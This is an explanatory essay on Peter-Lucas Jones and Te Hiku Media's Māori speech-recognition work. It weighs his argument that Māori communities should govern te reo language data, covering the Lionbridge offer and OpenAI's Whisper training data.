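# Peter-Lucas Jones's case for Māori control of Māori language data

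## Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Peter-Lucas Jones is a Māori broadcaster and the chief executive of Te Hiku Media, a charitable tribal radio station and technology group in the far north of New Zealand. The station broadcasts in te reo Māori, the language of the country's Indigenous people, and since 2016 its staff have worked on software that turns spoken Māori into text. Jones argues that the recordings used to build such software should stay under the control of the Māori communities whose voices are on them. He also argues that large companies repeat the extraction of the colonial period when they train their own systems on Māori speech without permission. Both arguments grew out of his work at the station.

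### Jones and his posts

Jones belongs to four far-north iwi (tribes): Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. In *Digital Sovereignty*, a talk from a 2019 workshop on Indigenous peoples and AI, he recalled growing up around his grandmother, her sisters, and aunts, uncles and cousins. He said Māori families now raise children with "a mum and a dad in a western context" and wondered whether AI could restore some of the contact between generations that those households have lost.

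In 2012 Jones moved back to his home town, Kaitāia, with his partner Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian with an engineering background. Jones took over Te Hiku Media and Mahelona became its chief technology officer, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The two often speak for the station together, so it matters which of them said what.

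Jones also holds several public offices. He is deputy chair of Whakaata Māori, the Māori television broadcaster, where his appointment began in February 2017. Whakaata Māori's *Peter-Lucas Jones* also lists him as chair of the national network of iwi radio stations. He chairs the governing body of Te Aupōuri, and in 2024 he was a Northland regional councillor, as the NZ Herald reported. In September 2024, TIME magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. The accompanying profile, TIME's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2024), credited his team with a te reo transcription model that outperformed those of major international companies. His offices give him standing to speak about Māori broadcasting, but also a stake in who controls Māori language data, since he helps to run several of the bodies that would govern it.

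### The decline and revival of te reo

At the start of the nineteenth century, te reo was the main language of the country, and early settlers had to learn it to trade. Settlers outnumbered Māori by the early 1860s. The Native Schools Act of 1867 then made English the language of Māori children's schooling, and teachers punished pupils who spoke te reo. NZHistory's *Decline and revival* includes Sir James Henare's memory of having to go into the bush and cut the vine for his own beating because he had spoken te reo in the school grounds.

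In 1913, almost half a century after the Act, 90% of Māori schoolchildren were still native speakers, according to Te Tai's *War and assimilation*. The steep decline came when Māori moved to the cities. About 75% of Māori lived in the countryside before the Second World War, and two decades later about 60% lived in towns, where work, school and leisure all happened in English. By then, many Māori parents had encouraged their children to speak English to help them succeed. By the 1980s, NZHistory estimates, fewer than 20% of Māori knew enough te reo to count as native speakers. The Pulitzer Center report puts the low point at 12%. The decline seems to have resulted from both punishment at school, which attached shame to the language, and migration to the cities, which broke up the communities where people still used it.

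Māori activists began to reverse the decline in the 1970s. More than 30,000 people signed a petition in 1972 asking for te reo to be taught in schools. Kōhanga reo, preschools that immerse children in the language, began opening in 1982, and Māori-language primary schools followed. Parliament made te reo an official language in 1987.

The results are mixed. *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025), by Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori (the Māori Language Commission), reports that 213,849 people said in the 2023 census that they could hold an everyday conversation in te reo. This is the highest number on record, up from 148,395 in 2013, and equals 4.3% of the population (10.1% in Northland, Te Hiku Media's region). But among Māori, the share has dropped from one in four in 2001 to one in five, and fewer families use the language at home. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 paper that Jones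 wrote with Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, puts the number of highly proficient speakers at about 71,000.

### How iwi radio began

Māori-run radio was part of the revival, and it came about largely through litigation. In 1984 a language group, Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo, lodged a claim known as Wai 11 with the Waitangi Tribunal. The Tribunal hears complaints that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The group argued that the Crown had failed to protect te reo as a taonga (a treasure), and in 1986 the Tribunal agreed. Tribunal recommendations are generally not binding, and Mahelona (2022) noted in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that the Crown carried out those on Wai 11 "in varying degrees". The same group helped start the first Māori stations, and a permanent one went on air in Wellington in 1987.

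The next dispute was over the radio frequencies that stations need. In June 1990 Sir Graham Latimer lodged a claim for the New Zealand Māori Council, Wai 150, over the government's plan to auction radio spectrum. The Tribunal found unanimously that iwi had a "prior interest" in the spectrum, as Te Huarahi Tika Trust's *WAI2224 Claim* recounts. The government decided to tender the frequencies anyway. Matiu Rata, who chaired a far-north tribal council, condemned the decision in a radio interview preserved in RNZ's *Tendering of Radio Frequencies to Continue* (2006). A separate case about the sale of state broadcasting assets went to the Privy Council in London, which ruled in 1994.

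In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, a 2022 article about its history, Te Hiku Media credits the Wai 11 report and the Privy Council case with making iwi radio possible. The dates suggest that pressure mattered as much as verdicts. Waatea News' *The rise of iwi Māori radio* (2026) places the launch of more than 20 stations between 1989 and 1994, and Te Hiku Media had been on air for over three years when the Privy Council ruled. Public money followed, first through the agency New Zealand On Air and later through Te Māngai Pāho, a fund for Māori broadcasting. According to Mahelona, a later spectrum claim, over 4G mobile frequencies, funded the station's speech recognition research.

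### The archive and the elders' instructions

Te Hiku Media went on air on 10 December 1990. It belongs to five iwi, the four that Jones descends from and Ngāti Kurī. One early programme, *Te Hāora o te Reo*, broadcast interviews with elders who had grown up speaking te reo. The subjects varied, but the real purpose was to let listeners hear the language as people spoke it in the far north. Staff also recorded community meetings and the opening of ancestral houses, using tape recorders and later video cameras, and kept the tapes.

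In 2022 Mahelona counted about 1,600 older recordings in the collection, on cassettes, video tapes and some 600 digital video tapes. The count also included 3,500 hours of audio from November 2014 onward, which staff had tagged by speaker, topic and language. Lee reported in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, on the blog of the chipmaker Nvidia, that about 1,000 hours feature native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. One of the native speakers is Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa.

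The subjects the elders discussed matter as much as their way of speaking. In his 2019 talk, Jones listed medicines, foods, the plants that once grew along particular waterways, the ocean, the forest and the birds. He gave more examples in a December 2024 speech at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. kriskrug's account of that speech, *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*, describes recordings about every mountain and river of the region, with their names, and about traditional medicine and navigation by the stars. Jones asked why a healer takes bark from a tree that faces the sun rather than one that does not. The recordings contain answers to such questions, often from people who have since died.

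For two decades few people could hear the station's recordings. On 30 May 2013 elders and other native speakers met at Mahimaru Marae, a communal meeting place of Ngāi Takoto, to decide what the station should do as broadcasting went digital. They passed two resolutions, which *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) summarises as nurturing the Māori spoken in the region and using new technology so that it would survive. Mahelona remembers the elders agreeing that the stories should go online for the community rather than sit on cassettes in boxes. A practical reason was that 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the far north. The station decided against Facebook and YouTube and opened its own online platform in 2014. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of tape.

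In 2016 Jones began interviewing Māori speakers in their nineties. He wanted a transcript beside each interview so that learners could look up words and local expressions. Transcribing was slow, and very few people spoke the language well enough to do it. Mahelona, who had seen voice assistants such as Siri, suggested using a computer.

### How a speech recogniser learns

A speech recogniser of the kind Te Hiku Media first built is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. It learns from labelled data, meaning recordings paired with correct transcripts. The software cuts each recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy in each slice at each pitch. From those measurements the network calculates how probable each letter is in each slice. At first its answers are little better than random. The training program compares them with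 the correct transcript, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made that transcript more probable. It repeats this many times for every recording. Eventually the network gives high probability to the right letters even for speech it was not trained on, which developers check using labelled recordings they have held back.

The network's output cannot be corrected without a transcript to compare it with. The station wanted a recogniser because it lacked transcripts, but it needed transcripts to build one. Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, the station's chief operating officer, got round this by having volunteers read aloud sentences that the station had already written down, so that every recording would come with a transcript. Many learners who could not transcribe an elder's speech could still read a te reo sentence aloud.

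### The 2018 Kōrero Māori campaign

The station first asked elders to come in and read phrases, but that produced too little speech, and the station also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In 2018, with money from a government fund, it turned the reading into a competition called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). Staff wrote to every Māori community group they could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings.

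In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read more than 200,000 phrases, roughly 80 each, which gave the station over 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator, recorded 4,000 phrases. She told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that part of the appeal was the station's promise to look after the recordings while contributors kept ownership of them.

Sources differ slightly on the total. The Pulitzer Center gives 310 hours, while Duncan and colleagues write that the first model trained on "nearly 400 hours" from the campaign. By 2022 the collection had grown to 505 hours, according to Mahelona. Reviewers had checked only 148 of them, and 17% were rated "poor" in his figures, for example because of incorrect pronunciation. A crowd can produce labelled speech quickly, but a fluent speaker still has to check it. Even so, there was enough to adapt an open-source model from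 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, into a first te reo speech recogniser, with a reported accuracy of 86%.

### Measuring the errors

Developers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. They count the words it got wrong (S), the words it left out (D) and the words it added (I), and divide the sum by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

FLEURS, a public set of recordings for testing speech software in many languages, includes a sentence that begins *I ētahi wā ka tino hiahia te kaiako kia haere* (roughly, "at times the teacher really wants [the students] to go"). If a recogniser wrote *E ētahi wā kia tino haehae kē kaiako ki haere*, five of these ten words would be wrong, and none would be missing or extra. If it got the sentence's remaining five words right, the word error rate would be 5/15, or 33%. Lower is better, and "92% accuracy" means an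 error rate of 8%. All mistakes count equally, so writing *kia* for *ka* raises the rate as much as turning *hiahia*, the verb "to want", into a different word.

Duncan and colleagues found the faulty line in this example in FLEURS itself, where a volunteer had misread the sentence aloud. A recogniser that transcribed every sound correctly would therefore have a word error rate of 33% on that recording. The rate depends on the quality of the labels as well as on the software.

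### Why outsiders would want the archive

Good labels for te reo Māori are scarce, and money can only partly fix the causes. English-language developers can draw on thousands of hours of transcribed speech and vast amounts of English text on the web. For te reo, *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) identifies annotation as the main challenge.

At Te Hiku Media, one person transcribes each recording, a senior language expert reviews it, and the two discuss any passage they cannot make out.

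Other small languages are in the same position or a worse one. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) covers three Pacific languages, Bislama, Nafsan and Lelepa, which have about 32 hours of transcribed speech between them. Even a large population does not solve the problem. Ewe, a West African language, has millions of speakers, but when Keli, Sanogo and colleagues pooled the existing recordings for *Nufo* (2026), they reached 174 hours, the largest such set they knew of. Whisper, a speech recognition model from the American company OpenAI, still had a word error rate of about 38% after extra training on those recordings. Te Hiku Media gathered nearly twice as much speech in ten days from a far smaller population, which suggests that trust and organisation are the scarce resources. For this reason, Mahelona prefers "under-resourced" to the usual term "low-resource",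 which he calls insulting to a community whose native speakers are still alive.

A company that wants its products to handle te reo therefore has few sources of data, and the archive is one of the best. Its recordings of elders are also irreplaceable, unlike sentences read by volunteers, because nobody can record more speakers from the 1890s, whose te reo was barely influenced by English. Even the untranscribed hours are useful, because newer systems can begin training on audio alone and need transcripts only for the later stages.

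In kriskrug's account of the 2024 speech, the station also expected drug companies to want what the elders had said in the recordings about traditional medicine, especially about marine resources. The account names no drug company that had asked for it. Companies in the language business did start seeking out Māori speakers and their data a few years after the archive went online.

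## Why Jones holds that language data is a taonga for communities to govern

Around 2018 Lionbridge, an international translation company, offered Māori speakers US$45 an hour to record te reo. Te Hiku Media publicly refused and accused the company of digital colonisation. The offer is a hard case for Jones because he has to explain what would be wrong with accepting it, even though the speakers were adults who would be paid for their own speech and were free to refuse.

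Jones has not set the argument out in steps, but his speeches and his station's writing support a version with three premises:

1. Te reo Māori is a taonga.
2. Recordings and transcripts of te reo are taonga too.
3. Authority over a taonga lies with the community it comes from, so one speaker's consent is not enough to hand it over.

The first rests on his view that a language holds what a people knows. "Language comes from the land", he told a business forum in Melbourne in October 2025, and it carries "our science, our stories, our philosophy", as Harley reported. The second draws on his 2019 talk, in which he said that Māori have always stored data, in song, dance, cooking and oratory, and asked how they should store it now that they live differently. On this view, a tape of an elder is a new way to store what her family was already keeping. On the third, he said in Melbourne that "each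 community must maintain control of its data". The clause about one speaker's consent goes further than those words, but Te Hiku Media's refusal of the Lionbridge offer implies it, and *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) contains something close to it. That paper is by Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and practitioners formed in 2015 to campaign for Māori authority over Māori data.

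### The legal standing of te reo

The first premise has the firmest legal support, most of it from the Wai 11 claim. The English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ. In the English text, the Crown guaranteed Māori their "lands and estates, forests, fisheries and other properties", which does not obviously include language. In the Māori text, it guaranteed *te tino rangatiratanga*, or "the fullness of control", over their lands, their villages and *o ratou taonga katoa*. Hirini Moko Mead, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Waitangi Tribunal that the last phrase meant "all their valued customs and possessions". The Tribunal had decided in earlier cases that taonga could be intangible, and it found that "there can be only one answer" to whether te reo was a taonga, which was that it was (Waitangi Tribunal, 1986).

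The Tribunal also gave weight to the word "guarantee". It held that the Crown had to take active steps to keep the language alive and could not simply tolerate it.

This finding concerned the Crown's duties, and the courts had taken a narrower view. In 1979 the High Court held that a Māori defendant who could speak English had no right to address a court in te reo, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Tribunal accepted that this was the law but found that it conflicted with the Treaty. Its five recommendations, listed in The Spinoff's *Making te reo Māori official*, dealt with the use of te reo in courts and public offices, a supervising body, schooling, broadcasting and bilingual public servants. None dealt with who may record the language or copy the recordings.

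Parliament has since recognised te reo as a taonga in the Māori Language Act 1987, which also made it an official language. A replacement Act in 2016 confirmed that te reo is a taonga of iwi and Māori and named them as its kaitiaki, or guardians, according to the law firm AJ Park's *Te Wiki o te reo Māori, WAI 262, and mātauranga Māori*. The 2016 Act also created Te Mātāwai, an independent body that leads on their behalf. But neither Act requires a private company to ask anyone's permission before it records a willing speaker.

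### Whether a language belongs to everyone who speaks it

The best-known objection to Te Hiku Media's stand came from another Māori technologist, Karaitiana Taiuru. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, a blog post about the Lionbridge dispute, he wrote that te reo "is not owned by one person, one Iwi or Māori". He argued that campaigners had fought for everyone to use it, and that taxpayers were spending just under NZ$99 million on Māori broadcasting and language bodies in the 2018 budget, not counting schools. He asked how anyone could colonise a public language.

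The 1986 report partly supports him. The Tribunal described Māori culture as part of New Zealand's heritage, and its remedy for the decline of te reo was for more people to use the language more often. Holding back speech data seems to conflict with that aim.

Jones can reply that his claim concerns recordings and leaves everyone free to learn and speak the language. His own station broadcasts it to anyone with a radio. Anyone may write in English without gaining a right to their neighbour's letters, and a language can likewise be open to all while particular collections of it are not. I think the reply succeeds, but it limits what the first premise can show. The status of te reo gives Māori a strong claim that the state should protect it, but does not by itself give anyone control over data. The argument therefore depends heavily on the other two premises.

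### What copyright protects

Copyright covers particular works and recordings in te reo, but not the language's words, grammar or sounds. It also doesn't cover facts, such as which side of a tree a healer takes bark from. In New Zealand the first owner of a sound recording is normally whoever arranged for it to be made, which for a radio interview usually means the station. The speaker may hold a separate copyright in what she said if the words were her own, but a story that her ancestors told for centuries is too old to qualify.

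Copyright also expires. The Copyright Act 1994 set the term for sound recordings at 50 years, so the station's rights in an interview it broadcast in 1991 would last until the end of 2041. New Zealand has agreed with the European Union to lengthen the term to 70 years, which would move the date to the end of 2061.

Te Hiku Media can therefore use copyright today against someone who copies its tapes, but not to protect the knowledge in them or to stop Lionbridge recording somebody new. The law also has no category for something that a family should guard indefinitely. People at a 2019 meeting on intellectual property in Kaitāia discussed this mismatch. The foreword to the meeting's report, Science for Technological Innovation's *Māori Data Futures Hui* (2019), calls Māori data a taonga that does not need to fit into a European economic model only a couple of hundred years old.

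### From the language to the recordings

The second premise has less official backing. In *Is data a taonga?* (2018), Stats NZ, the government statistics agency, put the question to a panel that included Taiuru and presented it as one for the experts to answer. Te Mana Raraunga opens its web page on the principles with a saying by Moe Milne of the Ngāti Hine people, *He taonga te data i tangohia mai i te tangata, i te mea ora*, which roughly means that data taken from a person, from a living thing, is a taonga. Te Hiku Media took the same position in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*. The article adds that data should not sit like a relic in a museum, so the station is not calling it a taonga in order to lock it away.

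Archivists treated film and sound as taonga before anyone wanted recordings for training AI. *He Rautaki Mātauranga Māori Strategy*, from New Zealand's audiovisual archive, Ngā Taonga, credits earlier Māori thinkers, including the film-maker Barry Barclay, with the view that each taonga in the collection has its own mana (authority or standing) and must be cared for properly. This history counts against any suspicion that Te Hiku Media invented the idea to keep out a competitor. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) extends taonga status to research data about Māori or generated by or for them.

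A more serious worry, which Taiuru did not raise, is that the premise covers too much. Te Mana Raraunga defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. An elder's account of a medicinal plant fits that definition, but so does a voicemail in te reo. Most of the phrases volunteers read out in 2018 were presumably more like the voicemail. If all of this data is taonga, the word may seem to lose its force.

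One reply is that the principles leave it to Māori to decide which data should be *tapu* (restricted) and which *noa* (open). Calling a recording a taonga therefore does not mean that it must stay closed, and a community could put every one of those phrases online. The second premise then settles very little about access and mainly raises the question of who decides.

### The six principles

The network answers that question most fully in its six principles. Jones did not cite them in his 2019 talk, so the last column of the table is inferred from his speeches and the station's practice.

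| Principle | What it asks for | Place in Jones's position |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Māori control Māori data from creation to reuse, and keep it in New Zealand whenever possible | Central: each community controls its own data |
| Whakapapa (relationships) | Records show where data came from, why and from whom; categories serve Māori needs; decisions guard against future harm | In the background: staff tag recordings by speaker and consider the speaker's family ties |
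| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | People balance individual rights with those of the group, which sometimes prevail; data holders answer to those the data came from | Central: premise 3 depends on it |
| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Māori benefit individually and together, train their own workforce and work with other Indigenous peoples | Central: Jones wants Māori to be "the makers of AI" |
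| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Use of data upholds people's dignity and rests on free, prior and informed consent | Partial: he stresses the community's agreement more than the individual's |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Māori can act as guardians of the data, and Māori custom governs access to it | Central: the station calls itself a guardian |

The third principle matters most for the Lionbridge case. In it, Te Mana Raraunga wrote that collective rights will prevail over those of individuals "in some contexts", without saying which. Under the fifth principle, people as well as communities should give consent, and looser forms of consent need stronger governance to balance them. So the principles do not give the group a general power to overrule its members. Jones still needs to argue that a paid recording session is one of the contexts in which collective rights prevail.

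### Guardians and owners

Part of that argument comes from the difference between owning something and guarding it. An owner may sell a thing, give it away or destroy it, while a kaitiaki looks after it for other people and cannot dispose of it for private gain. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* the station describes itself as the kaitiaki of its data, not the owner, and promises that any benefit will go back to the people the data came from. The article draws on the anthropologist Merata Kawharu, who holds that guardianship also involves obligations to ancestors.

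Other Māori technologists make the same distinction. Amber Craig ran a workshop on colonial practices in data at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, paraphrased her view of information as a living taonga with its own life force and genealogy, "to be stewarded rather than owned".

The vocabulary is less consistent than this suggests. Te Mana Raraunga includes "ownership" in its definition of Māori data sovereignty, and Te Hiku Media promised its 2018 contributors that they would keep ownership of their recordings. Craig herself wants data to stay in Māori hands, and is working out how her community at Papawai Marae could bring back data about its land and water that others have taken.

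Another Tribunal report, on fishing in the far north, helps to reconcile the two ways of speaking. In a passage quoted by claimants in a later inquiry (Mokai Patea Claims, 2020), the Tribunal read the Treaty's guarantee as "exclusive control of tribal taonga for the benefit of the tribe", including members not yet born. An English-law trust works in much the same way. Trustees can exclude outsiders as an owner could, but they must use the property for the beneficiaries. On this reading, the station can refuse a company without claiming to own te reo, but would be wrong to sell the archive to enrich itself.

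Guardians can also make deals that let others use the data. Jones's conference biography from the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists, *Mr Peter-Lucas Jones*, calls him an advocate of "language data licensing". Unlike an outright sale, a licence lets a guardian allow one use and keep control of the rest.

### What is wrong with a paid, consenting sale

This explains why Te Hiku Media may turn down a request for its own archive, but not yet why a Māori speaker should turn down US$45 an hour for her own voice. Taiuru did not defend her right to sell, but it is easy to defend. Māori teachers, translators and presenters earn their living by speaking te reo and do not need permission from their iwi. Te Hiku Media itself offered prize money for recordings in 2018, so payment itself cannot be the problem. The money matters to people who, as Jones said of Indigenous communities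 in 2019, are often "at the bottom of the heap", and the poorest members would lose the most if the group could forbid the sale.

One reply is that the seller cannot know what she is selling. It can be drawn from Taiuru's own retelling of a story about the ancestor Māui. Māui wanted to win a race and asked his aunt Hine-Roriki to call up her wind. She refused, so he trapped her voice in a gourd and used it to summon the wind. Taiuru drew the lesson that a speaker can never get a recorded voice back or foresee its uses, which might include "the new voice of a future robot".

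This is a good reason for caution, but the person wronged in the story is Hine-Roriki, and what made it wrong was that she had said no, so the story supports informed individual consent. A company could meet the objection with a clearer contract limiting its use of the recordings. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes such limits. When the public broadcaster gave Te Hiku Media access to recordings for its language tools, the terms ruled out making money from the access and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed. If a company offered individual speakers similar terms, the argument from ignorance would be much weaker.

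A second reply, which I find more persuasive although Jones does not put it this way, is that selling speech also affects the speakers who don't sell. A speech recogniser learns the sounds and words that all speakers share, so once a company has bought enough speech, it can build a te reo product whether or not the remaining speakers agree. Buying enough speech is also cheap. The 2018 competition collected 300 hours, or about seven minutes per contributor. At Lionbridge's rate, the average contributor would have earned about US$5.40, and the whole collection would have cost about US$13,500. Even if each usable hour took five hours of paid work, the bill would be under US$70,000. The fee pays only for the speaker's time, and no single speaker is in a position to charge for what the buyer gains by combining thousands of voices.

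Similar offers have continued. An undated advertisement, Legal Tech Roles' *Māori Language Specialist*, offers freelancers between $8 and $65 an hour to help train AI. It says the tools will support "millions of Māori speakers worldwide", but the 2023 census counted fewer than 214,000 in New Zealand. An advertiser so wrong about the number of speakers is unlikely to know much about the people whose language it is buying.

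Still, the effect on others does not quite give them a veto. Workers who undercut one another have good reason to bargain together, and a union can ask its members to hold out, but most people would not say that a member who takes the job has sold something that belonged to the union. Māori speakers have a similar reason to negotiate as a group, because their voices are pooled. To show that an individual speaker has no right to sell, Jones needs a third reply, that part of what she would be selling never belonged to her alone.

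Premise 3 is strong for the elders' archive but much weaker for ordinary sentences. An elder who explains which plants grew along a stream is passing on what earlier generations taught her, and her relatives have a fair claim to a say in where it goes. But when a learner reads out "the teacher wants the students to go", she isn't passing on anything her family holds in trust. Sentences like that would have been enough for a company that only wanted a working speech recogniser.

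### Who speaks for Māori when iwi differ

Even where the group should decide, someone has to say which group that is. Taiuru objected to one organisation speaking for a language that belongs to many people. He pointed out that Te Hiku Media had a conflict of interest, since it was building the same kind of software as the company it was criticising. He also praised the station's work and thought both organisations were helping the revival. He does not reject Māori authority over data. Waatea News (2026) reported in March that he saw great promise in AI for te reo but warned against adopting it without Indigenous perspectives in national policy.

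Jones has partly conceded the point. "It's not about us making the decision on behalf of our people," he said in 2019, describing the task as taking ideas home and seeing whether people were ready to engage. The station did this for its own archive at the 2013 elders' meeting, and most of the tapes feature speakers from the five iwi it belongs to.

Other regions can do the same with their own speech. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes how Dr Keegan, a researcher from the Waikato-Maniapoto region, built a synthetic voice with the region's accent by recording a local authority on the language. Keegan called this "looking after my backyard first" and hoped that other iwi would use the voice as a template. If each community governs the recordings that come from it, nobody has to speak for all Māori.

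The dialects of te reo are close enough for their speakers to understand one another. If one iwi sold a company 300 hours of speech and the five far-north iwi refused, the company could still build a system that recognised much far-north speech, and the refusal would have achieved little. A common policy among iwi would need a national body. Te Mātāwai is an obvious candidate because it has a statutory role as the voice of iwi and Māori on the language, but that role does not empower it to stop individuals from selling recordings of themselves.

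Shared control is a looser standard than control by each community. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* calls for decisions about research data to be made "in conjunction with Māori", which would let outsiders share in them. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), a paper on language technology for Indigenous communities, likewise lists "shared control" among the common themes of several sets of Indigenous data principles, including Te Mana Raraunga's. The paper describes a continuing tension between keeping sovereignty over language data and benefiting from technology that could help revive a language. Shared control eases that tension, but Jones is asking for more than a share in decisions.

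So far, the premises justify Te Hiku Media in refusing any company access to the elders' recordings, but they do not give it authority over a fluent speaker in Wellington who wants the US$45. The station could urge her to refuse, and did so by publicly opposing Lionbridge, but the decision remained hers.

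## Whether training on Māori speech without permission repeats colonisation

The speaker in Wellington could turn down Lionbridge's offer, but nobody seems to have made one to the people whose te reo went into Whisper, the speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI took its training audio from the web. Jones's second argument is that companies which train on Māori speech without permission treat the language as settlers treated the land, and that they will then charge Māori for the result.

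### The comparison with land

Jones told a webinar in the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good series that "data is the new land." ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* reports that he linked this to his people's loss of land and his own family's loss of te reo. Mahelona made the better-known remark, "Data is the last frontier of colonization", in an interview with the Pulitzer Center.

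Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of Te Mana Raraunga, described to the same reporter a more literal link between collecting data about Māori and colonisation. After the wars of the nineteenth century, colonial officials counted the tribes to track how well assimilation was going. Even Taiuru, who had once asked how anyone could colonise a public language, was comparing data to land and natural resources by 2023.

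Māori lost control of their land mainly through confiscation and purchase. The Crown confiscated some of it after the wars of the 1860s, but much more was bought. From 1865 the Native Land Court made buying easier by turning land that a whole community held into titles in a few people's names, which let those few sell without the others' agreement. Lionbridge's offer to individual speakers resembles these purchases, while scraping the web is closer to confiscation because companies take the speech without asking anyone. In both cases the community loses its say over how its speech is used.

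On profit, Jones's example was Duolingo, a language-learning company that had wanted Māori data for its products. He said that the people who beat te reo out of Māori mouths would use the data "to sell it back to us as a service". This conflates Duolingo, an American company founded in 2011, with the teachers in the Crown's schools who punished Māori children for speaking te reo. The charge still has some force, since Duolingo's customers would include grandchildren of the pupils who were beaten, paying outsiders for lessons in a language their families should have been able to pass on. But Duolingo would be profiting from an old wrong, which is a lesser offence than repeating it.

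The third part of the comparison is dependence. Many Māori who lost land ended up working for wages on farms that other people owned. If an overseas company owned the only good te reo software, it would decide the price, which dialect the software handled and whether to keep it going. Jones and Mahelona accept some of this risk. According to the Pulitzer Center's report, they expect to need the large technology companies to get te reo voice assistants onto ordinary phones.

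### Whether copying takes anything away

The obvious objection to the comparison with colonisation is that copying data leaves the original in place. A family could no longer farm land the Crown had confiscated, but whoever put a te reo recording online can still broadcast it, teach from it or train software on it after OpenAI makes a copy. Copying even seems to help a language, which is why Te Hiku Media broadcasts te reo.

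Jones could answer that people can lose control of something they still have. If someone photocopies a diary, its owner still has the diary but has lost control over who reads it, and that loss matters. But the example depends on the diary being private, and audio on the open web is not. The answer is therefore stronger for an elder's account of medicines, which her family might have wanted to keep among people they trusted, than for a television clip that anyone could already watch.

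Copying also weakens a community's bargaining position. Te Hiku Media can set conditions for a company only while the company needs its data, and each hour of speech the company gets free elsewhere reduces that need. This harms the community, but much less than losing a farm would.

Taking data to train a model is harder to undo than taking land. The Crown has returned some land through Treaty settlements, but OpenAI released Whisper for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a trained model once people have downloaded it.

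### How OpenAI gathered the audio

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe how they built Whisper at OpenAI in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They collected 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. Their software first removed transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those written entirely in capitals. One tool then guessed the language spoken in each recording, and another identified the language of its transcript. If the languages matched, the researchers used the pair as an example of transcription. If the languages differed, they dropped the pair unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept it as an example of translation into English.

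After training a first model, the developers manually inspected the large sources on which it made the most errors and removed the poor ones. All of these checks concerned quality, and none covered whether the speakers or the people who made the recordings had agreed to their use.

Mahelona, Leoni, Duncan and Thompson (2023), all from Te Hiku Media's language technology project, Papa Reo, took up this question in a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They began by asking why Whisper had received so little attention while critics were attacking image generators for appropriating artists' work. Jones was not a co-author, so the post is evidence of his station's position more than of his own.

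The post's main questions were where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release the result. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted these questions in a blog entry with the same title (Willison, 2023). Radford and colleagues answer only the first question, and only with "the Internet". The last question is the hardest for OpenAI. If the speakers never agreed to OpenAI's use of their voices, releasing the model extends that use to many other people without the speakers' agreement, although programmers usually regard such a release as generous.

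In Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (April 2023), Jones called it "concerning" that a non-Māori organisation had released a speech model using te reo. He said companies were scraping data with little regard for any bias in it, "let alone any associated intellectual property rights". Jones, Duncan and colleagues made a stronger statement in their 2024 paper, writing that data sovereignty principles "compel" the station to use data collected with proper permission. They also described a "saviour" complex among technologists who want to be the first to cover every language.

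### What the 1,381 hours contain

The Papa Reo post and the press reported that OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The figure comes from an appendix to the Whisper paper, in a chart that lists it under translation. Te reo is not among the languages with transcription data. The 1,381 hours are therefore recordings that OpenAI's language detector classified as Māori, paired with English text.

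| Language | Hours filed as transcription | Hours filed as translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Māori | none listed | 1,381 |
| Hawaiian | none listed | 338 |
| Latin | none listed | 1,614 |
| Welsh | 73 | 8,263 |
| Swedish | 2,119 | 1,055 |

The Welsh figure is a reason to be cautious about the Māori one. Welsh ranked fourth for translation data, ahead of French, Spanish and Russian, yet Whisper translated it badly. Radford and colleagues found that most of the supposed Welsh data was English speech with English captions. The language detector had misclassified the speech as Welsh, and because the captions were in English, the sorting rule classed each pair as a translation.

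The same thing could easily have happened with te reo. The web is unlikely to have held more Māori than Swedish speech with English captions, since Swedish has about ten million speakers. The detector might have mislabelled New Zealand English containing Māori names as Māori, though this is a guess.

However, some of the audio must have been real te reo. Radford and colleagues scored Whisper's translations from 0 to 100 according to how closely the wording matched a human translation. The best model scored 10.2 on Māori, far below its 35.3 on Swedish but well above its 1.4 on Yoruba, a West African language with 432 hours listed. A model trained only on misfiled English could hardly have translated te reo at all. The true amount is probably well below 1,381 hours, but only OpenAI can measure it.

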